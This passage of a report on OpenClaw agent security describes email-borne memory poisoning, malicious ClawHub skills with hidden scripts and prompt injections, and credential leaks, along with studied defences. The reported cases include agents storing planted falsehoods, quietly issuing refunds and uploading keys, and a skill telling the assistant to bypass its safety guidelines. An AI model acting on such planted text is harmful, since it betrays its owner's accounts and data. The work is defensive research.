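Zhang and colleagues used the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, because Anthropic restricts the use of its subscriptions in other agent programs. The Claude results therefore come from an agent the researchers designed themselves. The results for NanoClaw and Hermes Agent are perhaps the most informative, since MemGhost had trained on an imitation of OpenClaw's workspace. Replacing the memory files with Mem0, a separate memory system that retrieves entries by meaning, did not prevent the attack either. It succeeded in 85.7% of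 background runs on both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

These percentages don't apply to falsehoods in general, because the benchmark leaves out those that the model would have stored and ignored. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 in which the agent then misbehaved. If the attack had failed in all 92 discarded cases, a success rate of 87.5% on the rest would be about 47% overall. That is still high for one email, and an attacker can test falsehoods the same way beforehand and send only those that work.

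The test also starts with the email already in the inbox, so it doesn't measure spam filtering. The researchers didn't follow the memories through weeks of normal use, when newer notes might have displaced some of them.

The attack succeeded less often in foreground runs, mainly because the agent's reply more often revealed what it had done. Hermes Agent stored the false memory in 92.9% of foreground runs, but its reply was inconspicuous in only 58.9%. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the cheaper models, often included its internal reasoning in the chat. It stored the falsehood in 98.2% of foreground runs but revealed the attack in most of them. A more polished agent that works silently is more pleasant to use, but it also makes this kind of attack harder to notice.

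Zhang and colleagues then had the owner ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw, the rate at which attacks fully succeeded in foreground runs fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the falsehood 67.9% of the time, so the question mostly gave the owner a chance to notice and repair the damage. On the Claude-based agent with Sonnet 4.6, about 23% of attacks succeeded even when the owner asked. Asking is easy and worthwhile, but nobody is there to ask when a background run reads mail overnight.

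### Why Walsh's emails failed and MemGhost's worked

Both experiments sent emails to OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and got seemingly contradictory results. The main difference is what the attackers wanted. Walsh's direct attacks asked the agent to forward private mail to a stranger immediately, which a well-trained model recognises as dangerous. MemGhost's email makes no immediately dangerous request. It contains plausible information that an attentive assistant might well write down, and the harm comes later, when the owner asks an ordinary question.

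Walsh's results also support this. The agent refused to forward the mail, but it kept writing the attacker's claims into its notes. A test that counts only forbidden actions would have recorded these attempts as successful defences.

The attack's success also depended on how the email was written. Zhang and colleagues tried five handwritten emails that openly told the agent to save the falsehood and keep quiet about it, some of which also used familiar tricks such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. All five had a 0% success rate on both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. An automated search that improved each email over up to 50 rounds on the simulated agent reached 40% on GPT-5.4 in background runs, but stayed at 0% on Sonnet 4.6. Only emails from MemGhost's trained generator got past both models. The models' training against known forms of injection had therefore worked, but MemGhost's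 emails did not take those forms.

The handwritten attacks in WhisperBench left nothing in GPT-5.4's memory that counted as a success, whereas Walsh's left dozens of lines. The scoring probably explains much of this difference. WhisperBench counts an attack as a success only if the agent stores the complete falsehood as true, and many of Walsh's early lines were fragments, reminders or reports of what someone had asked for. Walsh then built on such fragments for several days, while each WhisperBench attack used only one email.

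### Lies that look like information

An email about a changed address contains little that a filter for hostile instructions can detect. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) measured this in *When Agents Remember Too Much* with an attack they call GhostWriter. They wrote each planted message in two styles, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. A ChatGPT model asked to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the messages in the first style but only 6% in the second. DataFilter, a model trained to remove injections, caught none in either style.

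GhostWriter delivers its text by email or calendar invitation. Torres and colleagues ran 16 scenarios on five research designs for agent memory, each with four inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-mini. About 98% of the planted messages entered memory, and about 60% later changed what the agent did, for instance by making it send a message to the wrong address. None of the five designs is OpenClaw. Several of them store nearly everything they receive, so the 98% reflects those designs more than the skill of the attack. The 60% is more useful because it shows how often the models acted on a stranger's claim once it was stored.

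An agent that selects and rewrites what it stores in memory can still preserve planted text. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed planted statements to survive that process, partly by making a key phrase resemble a name, since models tend to copy names unchanged. Success rates reached 95% in some settings. The attacker in that study mostly talks to the agent directly, for example as a member of a team that shares one assistant, so the figure applies less well to a personal agent that only reads a stranger's email.

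Torres and colleagues also tested a defence that screens each candidate memory by its source, likely use and potential harm, and screens memories again when the agent retrieves them. With the strictest settings, under 12% of the polite attacks succeeded on three of the four models, and about 20% succeeded on the small Llama model. Performance on ordinary tasks dropped only slightly. The attackers did not know about the defence or adapt to it.

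Walsh explains that when a model reads that an address belongs to the owner, it can't tell from the wording alone whether this is true. General training can't teach it the answer, because the answer is different for every owner. The model can find out only by asking the owner or checking a record of who made the claim.

### What poisoned files make the agent do

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines the later half of the attack, in which the agent acts on what it has stored. The researchers ran a live OpenClaw agent on a Mac Mini, with a real Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. Their 12 scenarios include leaking passport scans and medical records, refunding customers without review, and deleting the agent's own workspace. They tested four models on 88 cases each, 12 without poisoning and 76 with it, and averaged the results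 over five runs.

The study divided the agent's lasting state into three parts: knowledge (the memory of facts and habits), identity (the persona, the owner's profile and the operating rules) and capability (the installed skills). The table shows the share of cases in which the agent carried out the harmful action without asking first.

| Model | No poisoning | Poisoned knowledge | Poisoned identity | Poisoned capability |
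|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 74.4% | 64.3% | 68.3% |

In one scenario, a false note said that the owner regularly refunded certain payments. When a later message requested the usual round of refunds, the agent issued them in bulk without asking for confirmation. Without the note, it had treated the refunds as a large financial decision and asked for confirmation first. In another scenario, the researchers added a web address to the owner's profile as a backup location. When a message asked the agent to back up its settings, it uploaded the access keys there. The model still treated the keys as sensitive, but it also treated the destination as approved by the owner.

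These figures measure how much a poisoned state weakens the agent's caution, not how likely a stranger is to take over the agent. The test program sent its prompts through Telegram, the channel the owner uses, and the poisoning prompts asked the agent to change its files, so the agent had good reason to obey. The researchers also wrote the messages that triggered the harmful actions. An attacker would need access to the owner's chat, or would first have to get the text into memory by a route such as MemGhost's. WhisperBench is a better guide to whether an outsider can poison the agent's state.

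In half of the knowledge cases, the researchers placed the false context in the same conversation as the request, so those cases did not involve lasting memory. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 80% of cases when the falsehood was already in the long-term memory file, and in 40% when it came up only in conversation. The other three models also acted on written memory more often, though for GPT-5.4 the difference was tiny (85.0% against 83.3%). Text seems to gain credibility from being in the file.

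Opus 4.6 resisted attacks best in every column. It almost never followed hostile instructions in a skill's description (3.3%), but it ran every skill that contained a hostile script because it did not read the code first.

### Three warnings and a lock

Wang, Tu and colleagues tested three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model on which poisoning succeeded most often. They added facts about risk to the memory file, for example that refunds are irreversible, and safety principles to the rules file, such as confirming before acting on outside services. They also installed GuardianClaw, a security skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any action with real consequences.

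| Defence on Sonnet 4.5 | No poisoning | Poisoned knowledge | Poisoned identity | Poisoned capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risk in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Principles in the rules file | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw, loaded at the start of each session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |
| GuardianClaw, installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |

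The checklist probably works best because it addresses how poisoned memory causes harm. It requires the agent to check whether an action traces back to a clear instruction from the owner and to treat stored notes and presumed habits as needing confirmation, so a false refund habit no longer counts as permission. The checklist does little against a hostile script, which runs outside the model's reasoning.

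The last row shows that an owner who installs the skill and does nothing else gets almost none of the benefit, because the agent doesn't open the checklist by itself, even before sensitive operations.

The scoring somewhat favours all three defences. Any request for confirmation counted as a successful defence, so an agent that asked about everything would have had a perfect score. The researchers measured how much a defence interfered with normal use only for a fourth one, called file protection. This is a paragraph in the rules file that tells the agent to show the owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval before writing it.

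With file protection, hostile changes reached the files 5.0% of the time, down from 87.0%, averaged over the four models. None got through with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4. The researchers then sent harmless requests of the same form, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details. The agents stored all of these without protection, but with it they stored only 13.2% on Sonnet 4.5, 10.0% on Opus 4.6 and under 1% on the other two models. Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that current models cannot distinguish hostile updates from legitimate ones, and that the protection in effect stops the agent from learning.

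The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. The rule told the agent to propose the change and wait, so an agent that followed it had not yet written anything. In real use, the owner could say yes, and the legitimate update would go through one message later. The owner would have to approve every new memory, which is a nuisance but much less serious than having an agent that never learns. Background runs are harder, because proposals would pile up until the owner returned, and people facing a long queue of harmless requests tend to approve them without reading.

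File protection is also weaker than its name suggests, because it is just another piece of text that the model has to follow. The agent can still write to the files. Walsh recommends going further and making everything read-only unless the agent needs to change it.

### Keeping the source attached

If neither the model nor a filter can recognise a false memory from its wording, the software has to record where the text came from. Ma and colleagues built a version of this for OpenClaw, called ZoneClaw. It divides memory into a policy zone that only the owner writes to, a trusted zone, and an untrusted zone for claims from outside. The process that reads outside content can record claims but can't act on the world. A separate process takes actions and never reads the untrusted zone. A gatekeeper moves a claim into the trusted zone only if something already trusted supports it.

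The test attacks reached both versions through emails, chat posts, a forum and a marketplace listing. Some were meant to make the agent secretly copy later messages to another address, and others to replace the source it consulted for information. On ordinary OpenClaw, 372 of 480 attempts succeeded. With the zones, 6 did, and the agent still completed the owner's task in 458 of the 480 trials. The false claims usually remained in the untrusted zone, where they could do little. The prototype separates the processes through their instructions and lists of permitted tools, so it would not withstand an attacker who could run code on the machine.

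The gatekeeper's rule can also block correct updates. If the accountant really has changed address and the only evidence is the email, nothing in trusted memory will confirm the change, so the agent should keep using the old address until the owner steps in. For tax papers, wrongly keeping the old address is probably better than wrongly accepting a new one.

OpenClaw's maintainers have since moved in a similar direction. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, as it stood in October 2026, describes labels that record whether each piece of indexed memory came from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system. The labels are stored in a database, where the model can't change them by writing text. Dreaming excludes untrusted text before the model sees the candidates, so repeating a claim no longer helps an outsider get it into long-term memory by that route. Dreaming also ignores sessions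 from scheduled jobs. The agent no longer loads daily notes automatically at the start of a session.

The design changed quickly during the year. In July, OpenClaw's *Dreaming* described the process as off by default; it is now on. Late that month, OpenClaw also acknowledged that it did not track where web or tool content came from within a turn the owner had started, so if the owner asked for a summary of a hostile page, the summary inherited the owner's level of trust. The October version treats everything the model writes after reading a web page or search result as untrusted for the rest of the turn.

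This blocks much of the route that Walsh used but leaves gaps. The taint depends on each tool declaring that its output came from the network, and some tools, such as those that read local files, do not. Walsh's agent and the simulated agent behind MemGhost both handled mail with a command-line program. If the tool that runs such a program makes no declaration, the email's text could be treated as the agent's own. OpenClaw also states that its exclusions do not stop a tool with enough access from writing directly to the memory files, which is how the summary job planted Walsh's false address. A further check may catch some of these writes. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, if the gateway has recorded a memory file as untrusted, it keeps the file out of the automatic context and logs a warning.

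The maintainers say the design does not make the agent immune to poisoning. Walsh's tests predate it. Ma and colleagues describe an OpenClaw memory without such labels, so their 372 successes are probably weak evidence about the current version. The new design still needs to be tested against emails like MemGhost's.

### Getting the text out again

Deleting a hostile email does not delete what the agent wrote about it. Walsh's victim removed the messages from the inbox, but their content stayed in the conversation transcripts and daily notes, from which the agent could promote it later. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories through to their repair, counts a clean-up as failed if it leaves the false meaning in place, for instance in a paraphrase, or if it removes good memories along with the bad one.

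OpenClaw now has a command that makes the agent forget selected sessions. It deletes the entries it can trace to them, along with search data and backups, and stops the memory system from taking in those sessions again. The maintainers say it can miss direct edits to files, untracked paraphrases, the original transcripts and copies held by other agents. An owner who suspects poisoning therefore still has to read the files. Walsh suggests keeping them under version control, which lets the owner read only what has changed since the last review.

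Planted text may also change files outside the agent's memory. In Walsh's experiment, once the agent had rewritten the mail script with the false address, the script would have kept forwarding the victim's mail even if every false note had been deleted.

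## What can an installed skill do to the machine?

An installed skill can do almost anything the agent can do, unless the owner has set up a sandbox. Unit 42 says that installing a skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity, which lets it act through the agent's logged-in accounts.

### What a skill contains and who can publish one

A skill is a folder whose main file holds a name and description, which the agent sees in every session, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalSkillBench* that the agent reads the full instructions only when a request seems to match the description, and runs the scripts when the instructions call for them. Because the publisher writes the description, they influence when the agent loads the rest.

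*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, found code files in about 10% of 67,453 public skills collected from ClawHub on 31 May 2026. Skills without code files can still do harm, because their prose instructions can include commands for the agent to run or links to programs it should download.

Almost anyone can publish a skill. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), in early 2026 a publisher needed only the skill's main file and an account more than a week old, and no marketplace tied a skill to a verified identity. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub is still open to publishing and relies on scans, user reports and bans to deal with abuse.

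### Instructions, scripts and fake setup steps

A hostile instruction in a skill works much like one in a web page, in that the model reads it and may refuse to follow it. But the skill's author has an advantage over the web page's author, because the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill its owner installed.

The model can run a hostile script without ever opening the file to read it. Hostile scripts got past Claude Opus 4.6 this way in the poisoning tests described earlier.

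Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills, some with the attack in code and others with it in instructions. They had a real coding agent load each skill in an isolated test environment and recorded what happened on the machine. The intended harm occurred in 94.5% of the code attacks and 75.8% of the instruction attacks. Their system revised failed attempts using feedback from the test, so these figures are more useful for comparing the two kinds than for predicting how often an attack would work on an owner's machine. They also built attacks that combine the two. The instructions tell the agent to prepare a file, and a script then uses that file to do the damage, so neither part has to look malicious alone.

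Most real attackers have used a simpler method, disguising malware as a program that must be installed before the skill will work. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sites, 86.3% did this, often giving the program a name like "openclaw-agent". The agent may install it or ask the owner to. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, describes a campaign in which agents told their owners that the program was required, and a dialog box then asked for the owner's password. People may accept such a request from their own assistant even if they would distrust it on an unfamiliar website.

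### "What Would Elon Do?"

In late January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which promised to help people think like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that anyone who used it got a message saying they had been "harmlessly" hacked.

O'Reilly also wanted to show how easily a publisher could fake popularity. He told The Stack that ClawHub encouraged users to sort skills by popularity but didn't check whether the same person was downloading a skill repeatedly. A short script added more than 4,000 downloads and sent the skill to the top of the charts. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

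Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco, a network equipment company, then tested the skill on OpenClaw to introduce Cisco's skill scanner. The scanner reported nine problems, two critical and five of high severity. One critical finding was an instruction to run a command that silently sent data to the skill author's server. The other was a prompt injection that told the assistant to bypass its safety guidelines and run the command without asking. The high-severity findings included shell commands in the skill's workflow and a malicious payload in the skill file. The researchers called the skill "functionally malware" and concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively".

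Of the nine findings, those that Chang and colleagues describe are mostly steps in a single attack, in which the text gets the model to run a command and the command contacts a server. The Cisco article mentions the inflated ranking but not that O'Reilly had built the skill as a demonstration, so readers could easily mistake the skill for a criminal's work.

The attack also depended on the model following the hostile prompt. O'Reilly put that prompt in a rules file that the model reads when the skill starts, according to a copy of MITRE's case file at Prompt Risk DB. A more cautious model might not have followed it. Chang and colleagues don't name the model they used, so their test shows that OpenClaw did not stop the command, but it doesn't show how many models would have issued it.

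Fixing ClawHub's download counter took more than one attempt. The security company Silverfort found that the normal download path limited repeated requests, but anyone could raise a skill's count directly by calling an exposed function behind that path, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*.

### Hundreds of fake tools

Criminals were already exploiting ClawHub when O'Reilly's experiment became public. On 1 February, the security company Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub were malicious. Of those 341, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Koi wrote its report in the voice of an OpenClaw agent called Alex, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated each finding.

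The attackers disguised their skills as tools that many people would want or hope to profit from. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, and 34 trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket. Another 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's command-line tool, and 28 posed as automatic updaters.

Their documentation looked professional and included a fake prerequisite. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not scan. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats and the keys that developers use to log in to servers.

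A few skills worked differently. One posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's settings file, which can contain access keys. Two Polymarket tools had what looked like a working search function, with one hostile line hidden in the code. That line ran during an ordinary search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, found that one of these tools gave the attacker a live command line on the victim's machine, which could stay open after the agent had finished its task. Removing a skill may not be enough, because according to Unit 42, some of the fake updaters also created a scheduled job that kept contacting the attackers afterward.

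Other researchers arrived at very different totals. In *ClawHavoc*, the Chinese security company Antiy attributed its count to a mass upload by attackers who had registered as developers. The security company Snyk reported a much lower count in *Technical Report* (2026).

| Source | Date of the count | Malicious skills | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | An audit of every skill on ClawHub |
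| Antiy | By 5 February | At least 1,184 | Skills tied to twelve publisher accounts |
| *Technical Report* | Early 2026 | 76 of 3,984 | Cases confirmed by hand, with many flagged skills left unreviewed |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 of more than 10,700 | Continued scanning as the marketplace grew |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 206 of 67,453 | ClawHub's own automatic verdicts |

Attackers often republish the same skill under new names, and *Technical Report* counts each copy separately. A few people can therefore produce a large total. One account published 677 of Antiy's 1,184 skills, and two accounts published 81% of the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected. The drop in the table's malicious share, from about 12% to 0.3%, is weak evidence that ClawHub became forty times safer. ClawHub had removed many of the early skills by May, the criteria differ, and Koc and colleagues say their data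 should not be used to estimate how common malicious skills are.

None of these figures is a count of victims. Koi doesn't say how many people installed the skills. Some owners would have ignored the fake prerequisite, and some downloads may have come from researchers or scripts. Unit 42 found the main ClawHavoc server still active more than three months after its exposure, which suggests the operators thought the campaign was worth continuing. O'Reilly's experiment does confirm that real developers would download an unknown skill from the top of the charts.

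### What got through after February

The February reports led ClawHub to add VirusTotal and its own auditing system, ClawScan. In June, Unit 42 reported on five hostile skills that had remained available despite this screening.

Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as Mac assistants for users of the charting site TradingView. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills to deliver a different password stealer from a new server. ClawHub had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from a file designed to be too large for many scanners to process.

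The last two skills made money without installing malware. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time it ran, it fetched a product list from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to use the referral links in it. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time, and the owner would see what looked like expert advice from the assistant. The other skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents their share, and outside buyers could then mistake the agents' activity for real demand. Antivirus engines have nothing to detect in schemes like these, because the agent is only following instructions and using services it already has access to. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

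By August, attackers were also copying useful skills and adding malicious code later, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. An audit of the first version would not find that code. The article cites research by Zenity Labs, which found one family of such skills with 1.7 million downloads. That figure may not reflect the number of victims, because ClawHub's download counter has been manipulated.

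The most recent campaign, which AIR Security described on 26 November, targets people who use coding agents such as Claude Code. Since July, attackers have published "improved" copies of popular skills that install a Windows trojan that can steal credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). AIR Security found the malware in 487 public code repositories, 413 of them forks (copies made with GitHub's copy function). One fake skill was still listed on skills.sh, another marketplace, with three security audits marked as passed.

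Twenty of the 487 repositories were one developer's genuine projects, which the attacker had altered using a stolen GitHub token. The theft and use of that token are firmer evidence of a victim than any download count. ThreatRoundup does not say how the attacker got the token, so the developer may not have lost it through a skill.

### How ClawHub screens skills now

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes how ClawHub combines several scanners. VirusTotal checks files against dozens of antivirus engines and lists of known malware. NVIDIA's SkillSpector analyses what the instructions and declared permissions would let the agent do. A.I.G, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, checks the instructions for vulnerability patterns. ClawScan then bases its verdict on all of these results and the skill's files and description. In the May data, it used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for nearly every verdict.

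ClawScan mainly checks whether the parts of a skill are consistent with each other. For example, a skill that posts to social media needs access to an account, so that request is normal if the description mentions it, but a calculator does not need such access. The audit page gives a status, which indicates how the owner should respond, and a separate risk level. The risk level measures how much power the skill would have in normal use, so even a harmless skill can have a high one. OpenClaw warns that a pass is no guarantee. According to a notice on ClawHub, ClawScan does not run the skill, so it can miss behaviour that appears only during use.

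Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a simpler scanner that searches for suspicious patterns in code and text. At least one of them flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but all three flagged only 468. A single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan labeled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, but SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the skills that ClawScan labeled only suspicious.

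Much of this disagreement is unsurprising because VirusTotal looks for malware, while SkillSpector looks for excessive or undisclosed powers. But we can't tell from the figures how many malicious skills the system catches. ClawScan's verdicts are also automatic, and it receives VirusTotal's results before it decides, so some agreement between the two is expected. "Malicious" also covers more than malware here. One skill received that verdict because it advertised ways around the tests websites use to keep out bots, which may not harm the person who installs it.

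Guo and colleagues avoided this circularity by testing 12 detection tools on skills whose behaviour they had mostly verified themselves. The best tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks in code but did far worse on attacks in instructions. VirusTotal ranked near the top on malicious skills collected from the internet but near the bottom on the full benchmark, and the share it caught differed by up to 66 percentage points. The collected skills came mostly from one campaign that used well-known malware, which VirusTotal detects best. A marketplace that judged its screening by last winter's attacks would overestimate how well it catches new ones.

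*The sorry state of skill distribution* (Judson and Hess, June 2026) reported that the security company Trail of Bits had evaded ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh.

The scanners also flag many harmless skills. In a post from spring 2026, OpenClaw reported closing more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. Around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they leave out authors who never appealed and the post doesn't give the total number of flags. At the end of May, 25,504 skills, or 37.8% of the marketplace, had a suspicious verdict. One was a remote control for Roku television devices by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It did what it promised, but it could also receive commands in ways its description did not clearly disclose.

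Even an accurate scanner would raise many false alarms, because malicious skills are rare. If one skill in 300 is malicious, a scanner that catches every malicious skill but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would give about six false warnings for each correct one. If a scanner flagged more than a third of all skills, owners would probably learn to ignore its warnings.

### When the agent picks the package

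Attackers have published malicious packages for years on npm and PyPI, the main public repositories for JavaScript and Python code. Attackers there also use misspelled names, fake popularity and stolen publishing accounts. Guo and colleagues found a malicious calculator skill with almost the same code as a malicious PyPI package. Both gave the attacker a command line in the same way, and only the server's address and the place where the code was stored had changed.

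Agents also depend on these older repositories. In September 2026, attackers added a credential stealer to an OpenClaw memory plugin on npm, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). The stealer ran when the gateway started or the agent recalled a memory. The attackers reportedly gained access through the real developer's automated release system, so checking the publisher's name would not have exposed the attack.

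Skills can be harder to review than packages. O'Reilly told The Stack that a cautious user could once read a program's code before running it, whereas an agent decides what to do by interpreting a skill's prose. This is a problem for spotting subtle attacks, but a careful reader can still catch cruder ones. Most ClawHavoc skills, for example, asked in plain text for an unknown download.

That safeguard disappears if the agent finds and installs skills itself. A developer choosing a package can look up the author, ask a colleague or notice that something seems odd. An agent mostly judges a skill by its name, description, download count and documentation. The publisher wrote all of these except the download count, and may have faked that. The text advertising the skill can also contain instructions for the model, so an attack may begin while the agent is still deciding whether to install the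 skill.

Asking the owner to approve each step has the same weakness here as it does for changes to memory. O'Reilly argues that by the tenth prompt, people click "Allow" just to dismiss it.

Developers can also protect themselves by staying with a package version they have already checked. This works less well for a skill like the financial adviser, which fetched new data from its publisher every time it ran. An ordinary package can also download new material, but a reviewer might find that suspicious, while an agent reading a web page before answering a question looks normal.

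## How do keys and passwords leak?

A malicious skill can steal keys by sending out the agent's settings file. Keys also leak without malicious software, because an agent can leave copies of them in its notes, its transcripts and the services it talks to.

### Where an agent's keys end up

Most of an agent's credentials are API keys and tokens, long strings of characters that a program sends with each request to show which account it is acting for. A service normally accepts a key from whoever sends it, without requiring anyone to confirm the login on a phone. A copied key therefore usually works at once and keeps working until it expires or someone cancels it.

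| Place | What may be there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Keys for model providers, tokens for messaging channels, the gateway's own token | The agent, if it has no sandbox, and other programs running under the owner's account |
| Environment variables | Keys for the commands the agent runs | Those commands, and the agent, which can print the values |
| Context | Any key that the owner, a skill or a tool has put into the conversation | The model, and the company that runs it |
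| Transcripts and logs | Keys that passed through the context | The agent, other local programs, and anyone who gets an exported copy |
| Memory files | Keys the agent saved for later | The same local readers, and the model's provider whenever the agent loads the file |
| Backups and old copies | Keys the owner has since removed from the originals | Anyone who can reach the backup, which may include the agent |
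| Third-party services | Tokens the service issued, and keys that people or agents sent in messages | The service's staff, and outsiders if its access rules fail |

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent can read plaintext keys in the main settings file, the stored login profiles, the environment file and the generated lists of models. Moving a key from the settings file into an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts) keeps it out of copies of that file. However, an agent that can run commands can often still read the key.

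The gateway can also expose keys by mistake. *GHSA-8mh7-phf8-xgfm* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, reports that before version 2026.2.14, a request for the status of skills returned raw configuration values, even to clients with read-only access. Those values could include the token for the agent's Discord account.

A later entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-59261* (2026), describes how, before version 2026.5.28, an environment file in the workspace could override the owner's provider credentials. The agent might edit that file and so change which account it used.

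### Skills that put keys in the conversation

Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports a February 2026 scan of all 3,984 skills then on ClawHub, which found 283 (7.1%) with instructions that would expose credentials. These were working tools whose developers had told the agent to handle a key as ordinary text, so the key passed through the model's context and often ended up in a log or memory file.

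One skill, moltyverse-email, gives an agent its own email address. It tells the agent to save the API key to memory and to send the owner a link to the inbox. The link contains the key, so the key also ends up in the chat history. If the owner later asks what the agent did, the model may repeat the whole link.

Once a key is in the model's context, an attacker only has to plant an instruction in a later email that gets the model to repeat it. A script can prevent this by reading the key from a protected place and adding it to the request, so that the key never enters the context.

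The buy-anything skill does the same with payment cards. It has the agent ask for the card number, expiry date and security code in the chat, then put them into a command that sends them to Stripe. Stripe returns a token meant to let a seller charge the card without holding its number. The skill includes an assurance to the owner that its own service never receives the card details. That may be true, but the model's provider receives them and the agent's logs can keep them. After the first purchase, if the owner agrees, the agent also saves the full card details to memory, which defeats the purpose of the token.

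Two carelessly written skills can do more harm together than either does alone. Snyk describes prompt-log, a skill that exports session transcripts to a document without removing secrets. If the agent has also used moltyverse-email, the exported file can contain a working key, which the owner might then share with a colleague. Prompt-log does little harm if the agent has never handled a key in conversation, so someone reviewing it by itself could easily miss the risk.

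The prompt-log skill read transcripts from plain session files. OpenClaw 2.0 moved sessions into SQLite, a database stored in an ordinary file (Pogorelec, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, 2026). An old export script may no longer find new sessions, but the move doesn't remove keys from the conversation.

Snyk counted risky instructions rather than stolen keys. It used its own scanner and didn't report the false-alarm rate or how many people ran the skills. In a collection of the same size, it had confirmed only 76 malicious skills by hand. An automatic scan and a manual check aren't directly comparable, but carelessness may well have been more common than malice.

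### A stolen agent folder

In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks password-stealing malware, reported a real infection in which the attacker took much of an OpenClaw agent's folder. The malware ran a general routine that searched the machine for promising file types and folder names and copied what it found, with no special feature for OpenClaw.

The stolen data included the gateway token, the private key that identifies the owner's device, the persona file, the operating rules and the long-term memory.

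Someone with the gateway token can give the agent orders, but only if they can reach the gateway. The Hacker News (2026) also gives an exposed port as a condition. A default installation accepts only local connections, so a thief would need another way in before the token was of much use. An owner who had opened the gateway to the internet would be in far more danger.

The device key could let an attacker sign requests as the owner's device and perhaps get past checks that trust it. Hudson Rock did not report that anyone had done so, and much of the danger it describes is hypothetical. The theft itself is well documented, with pictures of the stolen folder.

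An owner can replace a stolen token or pair a device again, but the theft of memory files is harder to recover from. These files may describe the owner's contacts, appointments, work and habits, which the thief still knows after every key has changed. That knowledge would also help the thief write a convincing phishing email to the owner or the agent.

Hudson Rock expected criminals to build features for agent files soon, as they had for browsers and Telegram.

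### Moltbook's open database

Keys can leak through a service the agent uses, even if the owner's computer is secure. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. Within days of the opening, researchers found that anyone could read and change the site's database, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz.

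Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, which hosts databases for websites. Code in a visitor's browser can query a Supabase database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Supabase designed this key to be public, because it only identifies which project a request is for.

The protection has to come from a separate setting, row-level security, which is a set of rules about who may read or change each row of a table. For example, a rule could let only an agent's owner read the row with that agent's token. Moltbook had no such rules, so the database gave anyone with the public key the powers of an administrator.

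Wiz tested this by requesting a few rows from the table of agents. The database returned the tokens of some of the site's best-known agents. If rules had been in place, it would have returned an empty list or an error.

| What was open | Amount | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens | 1.5 million | Post and send messages as any agent |
| Owner records | More than 17,000 | Link agents to people, and write to those whose email address was listed |
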